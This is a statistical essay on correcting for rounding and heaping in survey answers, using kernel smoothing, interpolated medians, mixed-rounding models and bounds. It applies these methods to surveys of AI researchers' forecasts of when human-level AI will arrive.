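*Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* gives the asymptotic variance of the τ-th quantile as τ(1−τ)/f², where f is the density at that quantile. For the median, τ = ½, so the standard error with n answers is 0.5/(f√n). Answers heaped on round years don't have a density, so estimating f requires smoothing. At σ = 10, the smoothed cumulative curve for the 21 invented answers rises by 1.73 percentage points a year near the median. For 33 people with answers like these, the standard error is 0.5/(0.0173 × √33), or about five years.

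The published quartiles of the 2011 survey give a similar but less precise estimate of the median's standard error. A quarter of the answers lie in the ten years before the median and another quarter in the thirty years after it. The standard error is about 3.5 years if calculated from the density of answers before the median, and about 10 years if calculated from the lower density after it.

At σ = 10, smoothing shifts the median by half a year in the example, or by 1.3 years according to the lognormal formula. Both shifts are small compared with the sampling error of five years. The shift of 4.0 years at σ = 20 is nearly as large as the sampling error, and the shift of 6.1 years at σ = 30 exceeds it. Smoothing also makes the median more precise. In the example, a kernel with σ = 10 reduces the standard error for 33 people from 5.0 to about 3.9 years. Even with 1.3 years of bias, the typical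 total error would be √(3.9² + 1.3²), or 4.1 years, which is still less than the error of the raw median. So using the smoothed median would probably have helped with a survey as small as the one in 2011.

The same kernel would be harmful in a large survey, because sampling error shrinks as more people answer but the shift in the median does not. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 875 people estimated how long human-level AI would take, and their median answer was 20 years. A lognormal distribution fitted to their 15th and 85th percentiles (7 and 50 years) implies a standard error of about 0.8 years for the median. Smoothing that distribution with σ = 10 would move the median by 2.0 years, or 2.5 by the approximate formula, which is at least twice the sampling error.

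### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

Statisticians usually choose the bandwidth based on the sample size and the spread of the data. The best value depends on what the analyst wants to estimate.

When estimating a density, a narrow kernel gives a noisy curve because few answers contribute at any one year, and a wide kernel blurs the true shape. With n answers and a kernel of width σ, the variance is proportional to 1/(nσ) and the squared bias to σ⁴. Their sum is smallest when the two are of similar size, so the best σ shrinks as n grows, in proportion to n^(−1/5).

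A distribution function needs less smoothing than a density because its unsmoothed estimate is already unbiased, so the only benefit of smoothing is lower variance. In *Exact mean integrated squared error and bandwidth selection for kernel distribution function estimators*, Oryshchenko (2016) explains that smoothing removes error proportional to σ/n but adds error proportional to σ⁴. The best σ therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), faster than for a density. *Improved Density and Distribution Function Estimation* (2017) also finds that the best bandwidth falls faster for a distribution function. A median comes from the distribution function, so this is the more relevant rate.

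Both rates need a constant, which depends on the unknown shape of the distribution. The simplest solution is to assume a bell curve. For a density, Hjort and Walker give 1.059 times the standard deviation times n^(−1/5). Silverman's rule of thumb, named after the statistician Bernard Silverman, is a more cautious version:

$$\sigma = 0.9\,\min\!\left(s,\ \frac{\text{interquartile range}}{1.34}\right) n^{-1/5},$$

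where s is the standard deviation of the answers. Using the smaller of the two measures protects the rule from outliers such as 3050. With quartiles of 2040 and 2080 and 33 answers, it gives 0.9 × 29.9 × 0.497, or about 13 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 10-year bandwidth is therefore an ordinary choice for a sample of that size, though slightly narrow. An analyst who didn't account for rounding would have chosen a wider one.

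The next table keeps the 2011 quartiles and changes only the number of respondents, n. The last column uses a bandwidth of 1.59 × n^(−1/3) standard deviations, which comes from putting a bell curve into Oryshchenko's formula. The standard deviation is again taken from the quartiles.

| Respondents | Silverman's rule for a density (years) | Best width for a distribution function (years) |
|---|---|---|
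| 33 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| 875 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

At 875 respondents, both widths are below the rounding unit of ten years. At 10,000, the steps reappear. With equal heaps ten years apart, the density would rise and fall by about 5% of its average at σ = 4.3 and by 77% at σ = 2.2. The formulas give a smaller σ as the sample grows, which preserves finer detail, and in heaped answers the finest detail is the rounding. The rounding error doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so if σ is meant to cover it, σ should not fall below about 2.9 years for decade rounding.

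The benefit of smoothing also shrinks as the number of answers grows. For answers that follow a bell curve exactly, Oryshchenko's formula implies that the best kernel reduces the squared error of the distribution function by about 27% with 33 answers and 11% with 875. For some other shapes, Oryshchenko found that no kernel could reduce this error by more than 2% or 3% once the sample exceeded about a thousand.

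Hjort and Walker object to density rules for a different reason. They prove that if σ shrinks only as n^(−1/5), the smoothed distribution function eventually falls outside any reasonable confidence band around the raw one, except at points where the density is flat. They therefore cap σ at the value where the smoothed curve first touches the edge of such a band. For 95% confidence, the band extends about 1.36/√n on either side of the raw function.

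For the 21 invented answers, the band is 30 percentage points on either side, and even σ = 30 stays inside it, so the test does little to narrow the choice of bandwidth. For 875 answers, the band is only 4.6 points on either side. A smooth curve can't jump, so at a heap containing 10% of the answers it must miss the top or the bottom of the step by at least 5 points. If any heap holds more than 9.2% of the answers, no bandwidth passes the test, however small. The method assumes exact answers without ties, so a large timeline survey may have no permissible σ.

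### Heaps and automatic selectors

Many textbooks recommend the Sheather-Jones selector, which estimates the shape of the density instead of assuming a bell curve. The bandwidth that minimises the error of a Gaussian density estimate is, for large samples,

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;n\int f''(t)^2\,dt}\right)^{1/5}.$$

The integral measures how sharply the density bends. Sheather and Jones's method makes a preliminary estimate of the integral from the data and puts it into the formula.

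Groß and Rendtel explain why this method works badly on heaped data. A distribution with a spike at every round value bends very sharply, so the estimated integral is huge and the selected bandwidth is tiny. The smoothed curve therefore keeps the spikes as if they were real features. Groß and Rendtel found that the resulting estimates were often "completely useless" for self-reported data.

Silverman's rule does better because it uses only the spread and the sample size, and heaping barely changes the spread. But it still left bumps in both of Groß and Rendtel's German examples, partly because the rule gives a smaller bandwidth for larger samples. For the weights of 12,168 women, with a standard deviation of 12.7 kilograms, it gives a bandwidth of at most 1.7 kilograms, while many of the women had rounded to multiples of 5 or 10. For 6,096 people's monthly spending on eating out, it gives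 at most about 12 euros, while amounts above 100 euros were mostly multiples of 50 or 100. Groß and Rendtel had to multiply the rule's bandwidth by four to make the spending curve smooth, and that flattened it. With their own estimator, which models the rounding, 1.5 times the rule's bandwidth was enough.

Thornton (2026), in *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition*, tested how much rounding distorts kernel estimates. He rounded the measured weights of 5,173 American adults to coarser and coarser units, and compared each kernel estimate with the estimate from the unrounded weights.

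| Rounding unit (pounds) | Error of the ordinary kernel estimate (integrated squared error × 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.087 |
| 30 | 1.349 |
| 40 | 8.369 |

Rounding to 5 or 10 pounds hardly mattered, but doubling the unit from 20 to 40 pounds multiplied the error by almost a hundred, as false peaks appeared at the round weights. The error grew so abruptly because the height of the ripple depends exponentially on the square of the ratio of σ to the rounding unit.

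Thornton also looked at 1,019 smokers' reports of how many cigarettes they smoked a day, 42% of which were multiples of ten. A narrow kernel reproduced the spikes at 10 and 20, and a kernel wide enough to remove them also erased what he took to be real structure. The true numbers are unknown, so he based that judgement on how the curves looked.

Silverman's rule is a reasonable starting point for a small timeline survey. For a large one, the bandwidth it gives needs a lower limit based on the rounding. It is also worth checking the median at several values of σ, because no bandwidth selector designed for exact data can separate heaps caused by rounding from shared opinion.

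### When the event is only a few years away

A ten-year kernel suits answers that are decades away, but recent surveys often have much shorter horizons. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees when there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers made public gave a median of 2033, with quartiles of 2031 and 2036 and a range of 2027 to 2045. Of these, 22% answered 2030 or earlier, and 73% answered 2035 or earlier. The attendees were already worried about AI, so they probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do.

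The middle half of the answers spans five years, while the middle half of a normal kernel with σ = 10 years spans 13.5, so smoothing with that kernel would mostly show the kernel's own shape.

To see the effect on the median, take 59 invented answers that match all of those figures and the published mean of 2034.3:

| Year | Answers | Year | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 2034 | 2 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2035 | 9 |
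| 2029 | 2 | 2036 | 3 |
| 2030 | 7 | 2038 | 1 |
| 2031 | 5 | 2040 | 7 |
| 2032 | 8 | 2045 | 5 |
| 2033 | 6 | | |

Here are the results for several kernels. The logarithmic kernel has the same relative width as before, τ = 10/39, or about 1.8 years at a horizon of seven years.

| Kernel | Median | Middle half | Share before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 0% |
| σ = 10 | 2034.1 | 2027 to 2042 | 23% |
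| σ = 10, each curve cut off at 2026 | 2036.9 | 2032 to 2043 | 0% |
| σ = 1.4 | 2033.3 | 2031 to 2037 | 1% |
| Logarithm of the horizon | 2033.2 | 2031 to 2037 | 0% |

With σ = 10, the median moves by only about a year because nearly all the answers are close together, but the rest of the distribution is unusable. Almost a quarter of the smoothed distribution lies before the survey, and its middle half is three times as wide as that of the answers. The share with a 50% year by 2035 falls from 73% to 53%. Cutting off the curves at 2026 removes the impossible years but makes the median almost four years too late, an error of more than half the seven-year wait. The lognormal formula predicts a shift of seven years, but this case is well outside the range where the formula works.

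The sampling error is also smaller than in 2011. About a tenth of the answers fall in each year around the median, so the standard error for 59 people is roughly 0.7 years. A one-year error from the choice of kernel was negligible compared with the five-year sampling error in 2011, but it is larger than the sampling error now.

A bandwidth of 1.4 years, which corresponds to rounding to the nearest five years, barely changes the median. Silverman's rule gives almost the same bandwidth for these quartiles, 1.5 years. Even 1.4 years may be too wide for some respondents. The median and both quartiles are not round years, so many people evidently answered to the nearest year, and the right standard deviation for them is about 0.3 years. Others probably rounded to 2030, 2035 or 2040. A kernel scaled to the horizon gives nearly the same median as σ = 1.4, and an analyst could use the same τ for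 surveys with horizons of seven and 39 years.

Another survey from 2026 has an equally short horizon. Between April and July, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security practitioners about AGI for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The median was 2032, and 80% of the answers were 2035 or earlier. The researchers also drew a smooth curve, but they took its width from the respondents' answers. Each respondent gave a 10%, a 50% and a 90% year, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to the three years, with a different width on each side. They then sampled years from randomly chosen respondents' curves, replacing any year before 2026 with a new draw. The resulting curve shows the group's pooled chance of AGI by each year, not the spread of the 50% years. They reported the medians separately and warned that the curve depends on their modelling assumptions.

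Testing kernels on real answers would require the year each respondent gave. The national security survey's responses are confidential, and no survey taken in 2026 seems to have a public file of individual answers. The nearest substitute is *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum from around the end of 2025, in which people chose from 21 options instead of writing a year. The options were one year apart up to 2030, then 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045 and 2050, and much sparser after that. The median for AI that can do experts' intellectual work was 2035, but the poll's author thought it would have been about 2034 "if options were continuous".

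Here the rounding intervals are known, at least for people who picked the nearest option. Those who chose 2035 had a year between 2033.5 and 2036 in mind, so they could have rounded up by up to a year and a half but down by only up to a year. A bell curve centred on 2035 would put equal numbers of them on each side at any bandwidth.

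## Methods that estimate the rounding itself

If an analyst knows which years each answer stands for, as in the forum poll, or is willing to assume them, they can spread each heap evenly over those years instead of using a bell curve. The median of the result is the interpolated median.

### The interpolated median

Suppose the heap that contains the raw median stands for an interval that starts in year L and lasts w years. If n people answered, B of them before this heap and f of them in it, the interpolated median is

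$$M = L + w\,\frac{n/2 - B}{f} .$$

The fraction is how far into the heap you must count to reach half of the answers. In the example with 21 invented answers, half is 10.5. Nine people gave a year before 2050 and four wrote 2050, so the count goes 1.5 people into a heap of four, or 37.5% of the way. The year at that point depends on which range of years an answer of 2050 stands for.

| How people round | Years that become 2050 | Interpolated median |
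|---|---|---|
| To the nearest decade | 2045 to 2055 | 2048.75 |
| Down to the decade | 2050 to 2060 | 2053.75 |
| Up to the next decade | 2040 to 2050 | 2043.75 |

Someone who expects HLMI "in the 2050s" might well round down to 2050, and someone who takes "by what year" literally might round up. These two readings give medians ten years apart. Raising the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel from 2.9 to 10 years moves the median by 1.4 years, and raising it from 5 to 20 moves it by five. The assumed rounding rule therefore matters more here than any moderate change in bandwidth. No bandwidth can represent rounding in one direction, because the kernel is always centred on the reported year. The 21 answers fit all three rounding rules equally well.

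If people round to the nearest decade, interpolation amounts to smoothing with a rectangle ten years wide. The rectangle has a standard deviation of 2.9 years, and smoothing with a bell curve of the same standard deviation gave nearly the same median, 2049.1. Interpolation also makes the median change more gradually. When two people change their answers from 2050 to 2040, the interpolated median falls to 2046.7 after the first change and 2044.4 after the second, while the raw median stays the same after the first and drops ten years after the second.

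Spreading a heap evenly is crude, though. Six people answered 2040, four answered 2050 and two answered 2060, so the density of beliefs probably falls over these years, and more of the people who answered 2050 were probably thinking of the late 2040s than of the early 2050s. If the density falls in a straight line across the three decades, the median is 2048.2 instead of 2048.75.

### People who round to different units

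The formula also applies the same rounding unit to everybody in the heap. Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin dropped that assumption in 1990, in a study of the reported ages of Tanzanian children. They treated each answer as depending on two unknowns, the true value and the unit to which the person rounds.

*Truth and Memory* (Wang, Shiffman and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to smokers. A smoker who remembers 14 cigarettes reports 14, 15, 10 or 20, depending on whether he rounds to the nearest 1, 5, 10 or 20. Similarly, a researcher who has 2047 in mind might write 2047, 2045 or 2050. An answer of 2047 can therefore only come from someone who doesn't round, while 2050 can come from someone who rounds or someone who doesn't.

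The unround answers can be used to estimate how many people use each rounding unit. In an invented set of 100 answers, 12 are not multiples of 5, 18 end in 5 and 70 end in 0. Suppose people round to units of 1, 5 or 10 years and their beliefs before rounding are spread evenly over the final digits.

- People who don't round give a multiple of 5 only two times in ten, so 12 other answers imply 15 such people.
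- Of those 15 people, 1.5 should give a year ending in 5 by chance. The other 16.5 answers ending in 5 come from people who round to five years. Half of these people's answers should end in 5, so there are 33 of them.
- The remaining 52 people round to decades.

The shares can also be used to estimate how much an individual answer was rounded. An answer of 2050 covers one year if the person doesn't round, five years if they round to fives, and ten years if they round to decades. Multiplying the shares by these counts gives weights of 15 × 1, 33 × 5 and 52 × 10, so someone who answered 2050 has a 2% probability of not having rounded, 24% of having rounded to fives, and 74% of having rounded to decades. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of 2.6 years for an answer of 2050, 1.4 years for 2045, and 0.3 years for 2047. In effect, each answer gets its own kernel width, estimated from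 the data.

Real beliefs aren't spread evenly, so the full model estimates their density f along with the shares. The probability of an answer y is

$$P(y) = \sum_{g} p_g \int_{y-g/2}^{y+g/2} f(x)\,dx ,$$

where the sum covers the units g that divide y and p_g is the share of people who use unit g. The analyst looks for the shares and the density that make the observed answers most probable.

The shares can also depend on the true value. Wang and colleagues estimate that a typical smoker who remembers 22 cigarettes has a 28% chance of reporting the exact number and a 5% chance of rounding to the nearest ten. At 36 cigarettes, the chances are 8% and 21%. A model of timeline answers could similarly let the rounding unit grow with the horizon.

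It would also have to allow for two kinds of round number. Wolock, Flaxman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating distributional regression strategies for modelling self-reported sexual age-mixing*, found that people's reports of their partners' ages cluster at multiples of five and at multiples of five years from their own age. Timeline answers could similarly cluster at round calendar years and at round numbers of years from the survey date. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 15th percentile of the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was seven years, which looks exact but corresponds to the round year 2030.

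All these models assume that people round to the nearest multiple of their unit. Crawford, Weiss and Suchard (2015), in *Sex, Lies and Self-Reported Counts*, object that this is too strict, because it implies that a person who rounds to fives and reports 35 must have a true count between 33 and 37. In their model, the report starts at the true count and moves up or down at random, with a tendency towards round numbers, so the final report can be a more distant round number or a number just beside one.

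Wang and colleagues' data support the objection. For 16 days, 236 smokers recorded each cigarette in an electronic diary, and at clinic visits they also recalled how many they had smoked each day. The recalled counts heaped at 10 and 20, while the diary counts hardly heaped at all. Across days, the correlation between a smoker's recalled and recorded counts was only 0.29, so the smokers had misremembered as well as rounded. Researchers who forecast HLMI aren't recalling anything, but their beliefs may be just as imprecise. If a respondent never had a year more exact than "around 2050" in mind, the true value in the model is only a convenient assumption.

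### Groß and Rendtel's estimator

Most mixed-rounding models assume a particular shape for the true distribution. Groß and Rendtel instead use a kernel density, which can take almost any shape. Their algorithm works as follows when applied to years.

1. List the possible rounding units, such as 1, 5, 10 and 50 years, and give them equal shares. Estimate a pilot density with a kernel so wide that no spikes remain.
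2. For each respondent, consider every combination of a true year and a rounding unit that would produce the answer. Weight each combination by the share of that unit times the density at that year, and draw one combination at random.
3. Count how often each unit came up and draw new shares based on those counts.
4. Estimate a new density from the drawn years, with a bandwidth from an ordinary rule.
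5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early rounds and average the densities from the others.

The random draws are essential. If the algorithm gave everyone who answered 2050 the single most likely year, it would only move the heap.

This example uses the 21 invented answers, assumes that every answer was rounded to a decade, and starts with a pilot kernel with σ = 20. The pilot density is 8% lower at 2055 than at 2045, so about 51% of the draws for a person who answered 2050 fall before 2050. The kernel is narrower and the density steeper in later rounds, which raises this share to about 52%. The algorithm uses the other answers to estimate which side of 2050 is more likely, while a bell curve always puts half of the 2050 answers on each side.

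Groß and Rendtel tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 people, with 500 samples in each of four scenarios. The errors below are root mean integrated squared errors, which measure the distance between the estimated and true densities. They can be compared only within a row.

| Scenario | True distribution | Rounding | Uncorrected | Corrected | Unrounded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bell curve | To 1, 10 or 100 | 0.0330 | 0.0032 | 0.0031 |
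| B | Skewed, like body weights | To 1, 2, 5 or 10, mostly down | 0.2046 | 0.1271 | 0.1269 |
| C | Lognormal, like incomes | To units from 10 to 1,000, coarser for large values | 0.0133 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| D | Two peaks | Coarser for large values, mostly up | 0.2196 | 0.0159 | 0.0145 |

In every scenario, the corrected estimate was almost as good as one from unrounded data. In scenario A, the algorithm also recovered the shares of people using each rounding unit (30%, 40% and 30%) to within 0.3 percentage points on average.

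Real data are unlikely to give results this good, because the simulated people rounded exactly as the model assumes. The uncorrected column also exaggerates the gain to expect in practice. Groß and Rendtel chose every bandwidth with the Sheather-Jones selector, which fails badly on heaped data, and a sensible fixed bandwidth would have given a smaller uncorrected error.

### Estimating the direction of rounding

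An extension of the algorithm estimates whether people prefer to round up or down. In one of Groß and Rendtel's examples, a person has a true value of 12.6, which could be a wait of 12.6 years. She can round up to the nearest 1 and report 13, or round down to the nearest 10 and report 10. If 40% of people normally round to the nearest 1 and 60% to the nearest 10, and the preference for rounding down is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for 13 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for 10, so she reports 10 six times out of seven.

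The final digits of people's answers show which way they tend to round. If people prefer to round down, those just above a round number round to it more often than those just below, so fewer answers remain just above it. Among 12,168 German women, 691 reported a weight ending in 9 and 569 reported a weight ending in 1. Groß and Rendtel estimate a preference for rounding down of 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81, where 0.5 means no preference. In another survey, of 1,451 women, the estimate was 0.69, with an interval that barely excludes 0.5. For men, the two estimates were 0.60 and 0.57.

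An analyst can't use this extension to determine which of the three interpolated medians is right, because it still assumes that everyone rounds to the nearest multiple of some unit. Direction affects only which unit a person picks. Someone who rounds 2041 up to the next decade, 2050, breaks that assumption, and the model would have to treat her as rounding to the nearest 50 years.

The assumption does not hold perfectly for the German data either. With the Sheather-Jones bandwidth, the corrected density of the women's weights still has many small bumps, which Groß and Rendtel attribute to rounding that their model doesn't capture. For spending on eating out, Silverman's rule gives a smooth corrected curve with two peaks, and they doubt that both are real. They recommend adjusting the bandwidth by hand in such cases, so researchers still have to choose σ after estimating the rounding.

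The spending data show that the method can detect coarser rounding of larger numbers. At 25 euros a month, about 19% of households round to the nearest 50, and at 150 euros about 74% do. The same calculation on timeline answers would provide an estimate to replace the guess that people round to decades around 2040 and to half-centuries around 2150.

Groß's software for the method is free. According to its manual, Gross and Fuchs (2022), *Kernel Density Estimation for Heaped and Rounded Data*, it can add a recall error to the rounding error, which loosens the assumption that people round to the nearest multiple. It also accepts answers with known lower and upper limits, as in the forum poll.

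### Smoothness penalties and frequency filters

A roughness penalty can keep an estimated distribution smooth without a kernel. In *Modelling general patterns of digit preference*, Camarda, Eilers and Gampe (2008) estimate the true count for every value, along with the share of people who moved from each value to a neighbouring one. Many combinations of counts and shares would fit the data equally well, so they subtract a penalty for roughness from the likelihood. A stronger penalty makes the estimate smoother but fits the answers less closely, as a wider bandwidth does with a kernel. In *Modelling trends in digit preference patterns* (2016), the same statisticians extend the model to several distributions at once and let the habit of rounding follow a trend across them. They choose the strength of the penalty with the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that balances fit against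 complexity.

Groß and Rendtel point out that the 2008 model only allows people to shift their answers to the next whole number on either side. On a scale of single years, someone who means 2047 could report 2046 or 2048 but not 2050. Grouping the answers into five-year classes would allow a shift from 2045 to 2050, but would lose the exact answers.

Thornton treats a distribution as a sum of waves, where long waves give the broad shape and short waves add fine detail. In a sample of n exact answers, chance alone gives every wave a squared strength of about 1/n, so the usual filter keeps only the waves above this level. Rounding creates strong short waves, which a filter with a fixed level of 1/n keeps as if they were real detail. Thornton instead estimates the noise level from the median strength of the waves in the data. He also tested a combined method that first fits a few broad bell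 curves, then filters only the remainder.

The table adds both methods to his test on rounded body weights.

| Rounding unit (pounds) | Ordinary kernel | Filter with estimated noise level | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 1.349 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 8.369 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

The figures are integrated squared errors times 1,000. With the fixed noise level, the error at rounding units of 20 to 40 pounds was between 307 and 719. The ordinary kernel was best for fine rounding, but its error at 40 pounds was more than 400 times that of the combined method.

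Everyone in this test rounded to the same unit, whereas timeline respondents mix units and use coarser ones for later dates. The filter also treats both sides of a round value alike, so if everyone had rounded up, the smooth curve would still be too late. Thornton scored the shape of the density rather than the median, which the ripple from rounding distorts less.

### From a smooth curve to a median

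An analyst who wants the median can skip the final density and use the reconstructed answers. Bertarelli and Gardini (2026) do this for an Italian health survey in *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators*. They assume that smokers round to multiples of 1, 5 or 10 cigarettes, and that heavier smokers round more coarsely. They draw a plausible true number for every smoker from the fitted model, compute the median, repeat this many times and average the medians.

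The variance of the final estimate is the average sampling variance within the reconstructed samples plus the variance of the estimates across those samples. The second term reflects the uncertainty due to rounding.

| Daily smokers in Italy | Raw estimate (95% interval) | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cigarettes a day | 11.80 (11.57 to 12.03) | 11.83 (11.60 to 12.06) |
| Median | 10.00 (10.00 to 12.00) | 10.96 (10.62 to 11.30) |
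| Third quartile | 15.00 (15.00 to 20.00) | 15.99 (15.66 to 16.31) |
| Share smoking 20 or more | 23% (21% to 24%) | 12% (11% to 13%) |

Adjusting for rounding hardly changes the mean number of cigarettes, because upward and downward errors cancel. It raises the median by about one cigarette and nearly halves the share of heavy smokers, because the official definition includes everyone who reports 20, the number many smokers round to. The share of AI researchers who expect HLMI "by 2050" has the same weakness, because it includes everyone who rounds to 2050.

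Bertarelli and Gardini tested the method on 250 samples from an artificial population whose true values they knew. The raw share of heavy smokers was 74% too high when heavier smokers rounded more coarsely, and 35% too high when the rounding didn't depend on how much people smoked. The adjusted shares were close to the true shares. A simpler model of the true distribution gave similar results, so the assumed shape mattered little.

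The model's rounding rule matters more. It treats a coarse answer of 20 as anything from 15 to 25. If many smokers finish exactly one pack of 20 a day, the 12% estimate is too low. The diaries in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that few do, since they show almost no heaps at round numbers. Timeline surveys have no such diaries, and some people who write 2050 may be repeating a forecast they have seen and accept rather than rounding their own. The narrow interval around the adjusted median, 10.62 to 11.30, does not account for error in the rounding rule.

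### Bounds instead of a best estimate

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, studied an American survey that asks people for the percent chance of various future events. They used each person's other answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds. They then treated each answer as an interval and calculated the range of results the intervals allow, without guessing where in its interval each true value lies.

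Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, describes their rule for interval widths. A respondent who uses multiples of 10, such as 30 or 80, gets intervals at most 10 points wide. A respondent who also uses answers such as 15 or 35 gets intervals at most 5 points wide.

When a timeline survey asks each person for three years, the answers can help show how coarsely that person rounds. A respondent who answers 2035, 2050 and 2100 may be rounding to the nearest 5 years, so her 2050 could mean anything from 2047.5 to 2052.5. One who answers 2030, 2050 and 2100 may be rounding to the nearest 10, so 2050 might mean 2045 to 2055. One who answers 2050, 2100 and 2200 may be rounding to the nearest 50, so 2050 might mean 2025 to 2075.

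The lower bound on the median is the median when every belief is at the start of its interval, and the upper bound is the median when every belief is at the end. With a ten-year interval centred on each of the 21 invented answers, the bounds are 2045 and 2055. If the analyst doesn't know whether people round up, down or to the nearest decade, an answer of 2050 could mean any year from 2040 to 2060, and those years become the bounds. All three interpolated medians fall between 2040 and 2060.

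A few coarse answers can widen the bounds considerably. Suppose two of the four people who wrote 2050 round to the nearest half-century and everybody else rounds to the nearest decade. Both could then have meant a year before 2035, which moves the lower bound from 2045 to 2035 and leaves the upper bound at 2055.

The bounds are reliable only if the assumed interval widths are accurate. Gouret tested these widths with survey questions that first asked for the lowest and highest values a person thought possible, for example for a stock investment a year later, and then for the percent chance that the value would exceed a given amount. If a person's range implies a 90% chance and she answers 60%, her answer represents an interval at least 30 points wide. More than half of the answers of 50% were grossly rounded in this sense, and so were many answers at other multiples of 10, for which Manski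 and Molinari had assumed intervals only 10 points wide.

The rule could also fail for timeline respondents because people round later dates more coarsely. Someone whose 10% year is 2035 may have rounded her 50% year to the nearest half-century, so a rounding width inferred from the earlier date would be too small for the later one.

### Thirty-five answers or 2,700

A survey with 35 answers has too little information to estimate a mixture of rounding units. If the true shares are those of the 100 invented answers above, the 95% interval for the share of people who round to decades is 52% plus or minus 26 percentage points. Only about four of the 35 answers would not be multiples of 5, far too few to reveal a preference for rounding up or down. With 2,700 answers, more than 300 would not be multiples of 5, and the interval would shrink to plus or minus 3 points. The 2023 Expert Survey on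 Progress in AI had slightly more than 2,700 participants, but far fewer answered any one version of a question.

Groß and Rendtel's density would also estimate the median of a small survey poorly. For the 21 invented answers, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of about 15 years, and smoothing the reconstructed years by that much puts the median near 2052. Without that smoothing, the median of the reconstructed years, averaged over many draws as Bertarelli and Gardini do, would be about 2049. Most of the difference comes from the final smoothing, not from rounding. A smoothness penalty would have the same effect, because with so few answers it largely determines the density's shape.

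Thornton's filters need large samples too. He ranked seven methods (1 is best) on unrounded samples from 15 standard test distributions. With samples of 100, his combined method had an average rank of 4.9 and the filter alone 3.9, while the best conventional bandwidth had 2.5. With samples of 5,000, his two methods came first and second. With 2,700 survey answers, they could produce a good curve of the responses, provided that mixed rounding units don't make them inaccurate.

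For a survey like the one in 2011, the interpolated median and the bounds are enough, because the sampling error is about five years and a more elaborate correction for rounding would add little. Calculating the interpolated median would require the number of people who answered 2050, which Sandberg and Bostrom didn't publish. The bounds can be calculated from just the raw median and the largest rounding unit.

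Increasing the number of answers from 875 to 2,700 would reduce the standard error of the median wait for HLMI from about 0.8 years to under half a year, but with decade rounding the bounds would still be ten years apart. A mixed-rounding model could narrow this range a great deal, because it uses the answers that aren't round numbers and each person's three dates.

The papers behind these methods test them on ages, body weights, cigarettes, spending and stated probabilities. In their analyses of timeline surveys, Sandberg and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues, and Adamczewski use kernels, trimmed means or fitted curves, but none of them estimates how respondents rounded. Researchers could try these methods on the anonymised answers from 2023, provided the model treated "never" as a separate answer.

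If nearly all respondents write years ending in zero, even 2,700 answers would not show whether they round to the nearest decade or always up. Manski and Molinari suggest asking respondents how much they rounded and why. A timeline survey could ask everyone who writes 2050 for the earliest and latest years they would have rounded to 2050.

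## How large surveys of AI researchers build their forecast curves

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI fits a separate curve to each respondent's three answers, then averages the curves. Its headline result is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 round.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, from 2016. The 2022 and 2023 rounds repeated most of its questions. Katja Grace also led a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) uses the 2023 round's figure of 2047 and calls it a "median estimate", but it isn't the median of the respondents' answers. Respondents who were asked for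 a number of years gave a median of 20, which is 2043.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent to a timing question gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format. These pairs are points on that person's curve of probability against time. The fixed years for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40, while most of the survey's other questions use 50 instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the survey rounds remain comparable.

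To fill in the rest of the curve, the analysts use a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^{t} u^{k-1}e^{-u/\theta}\,du .$$

Here t is the wait in years, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The curve starts at zero, so none of it lies before the survey, and it has a long tail of late dates. For each respondent, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise

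$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.

Suppose a respondent gives the median answers from 2023, which were waits of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.5 closely fits these answers, with 10.5% at 5 years, 51% at 20 and 89% at 50. Its standard deviation is about 20 years, twice the width of the kernel that Sandberg and Bostrom used.

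The last step is to average all the curves at each date:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t) .$$

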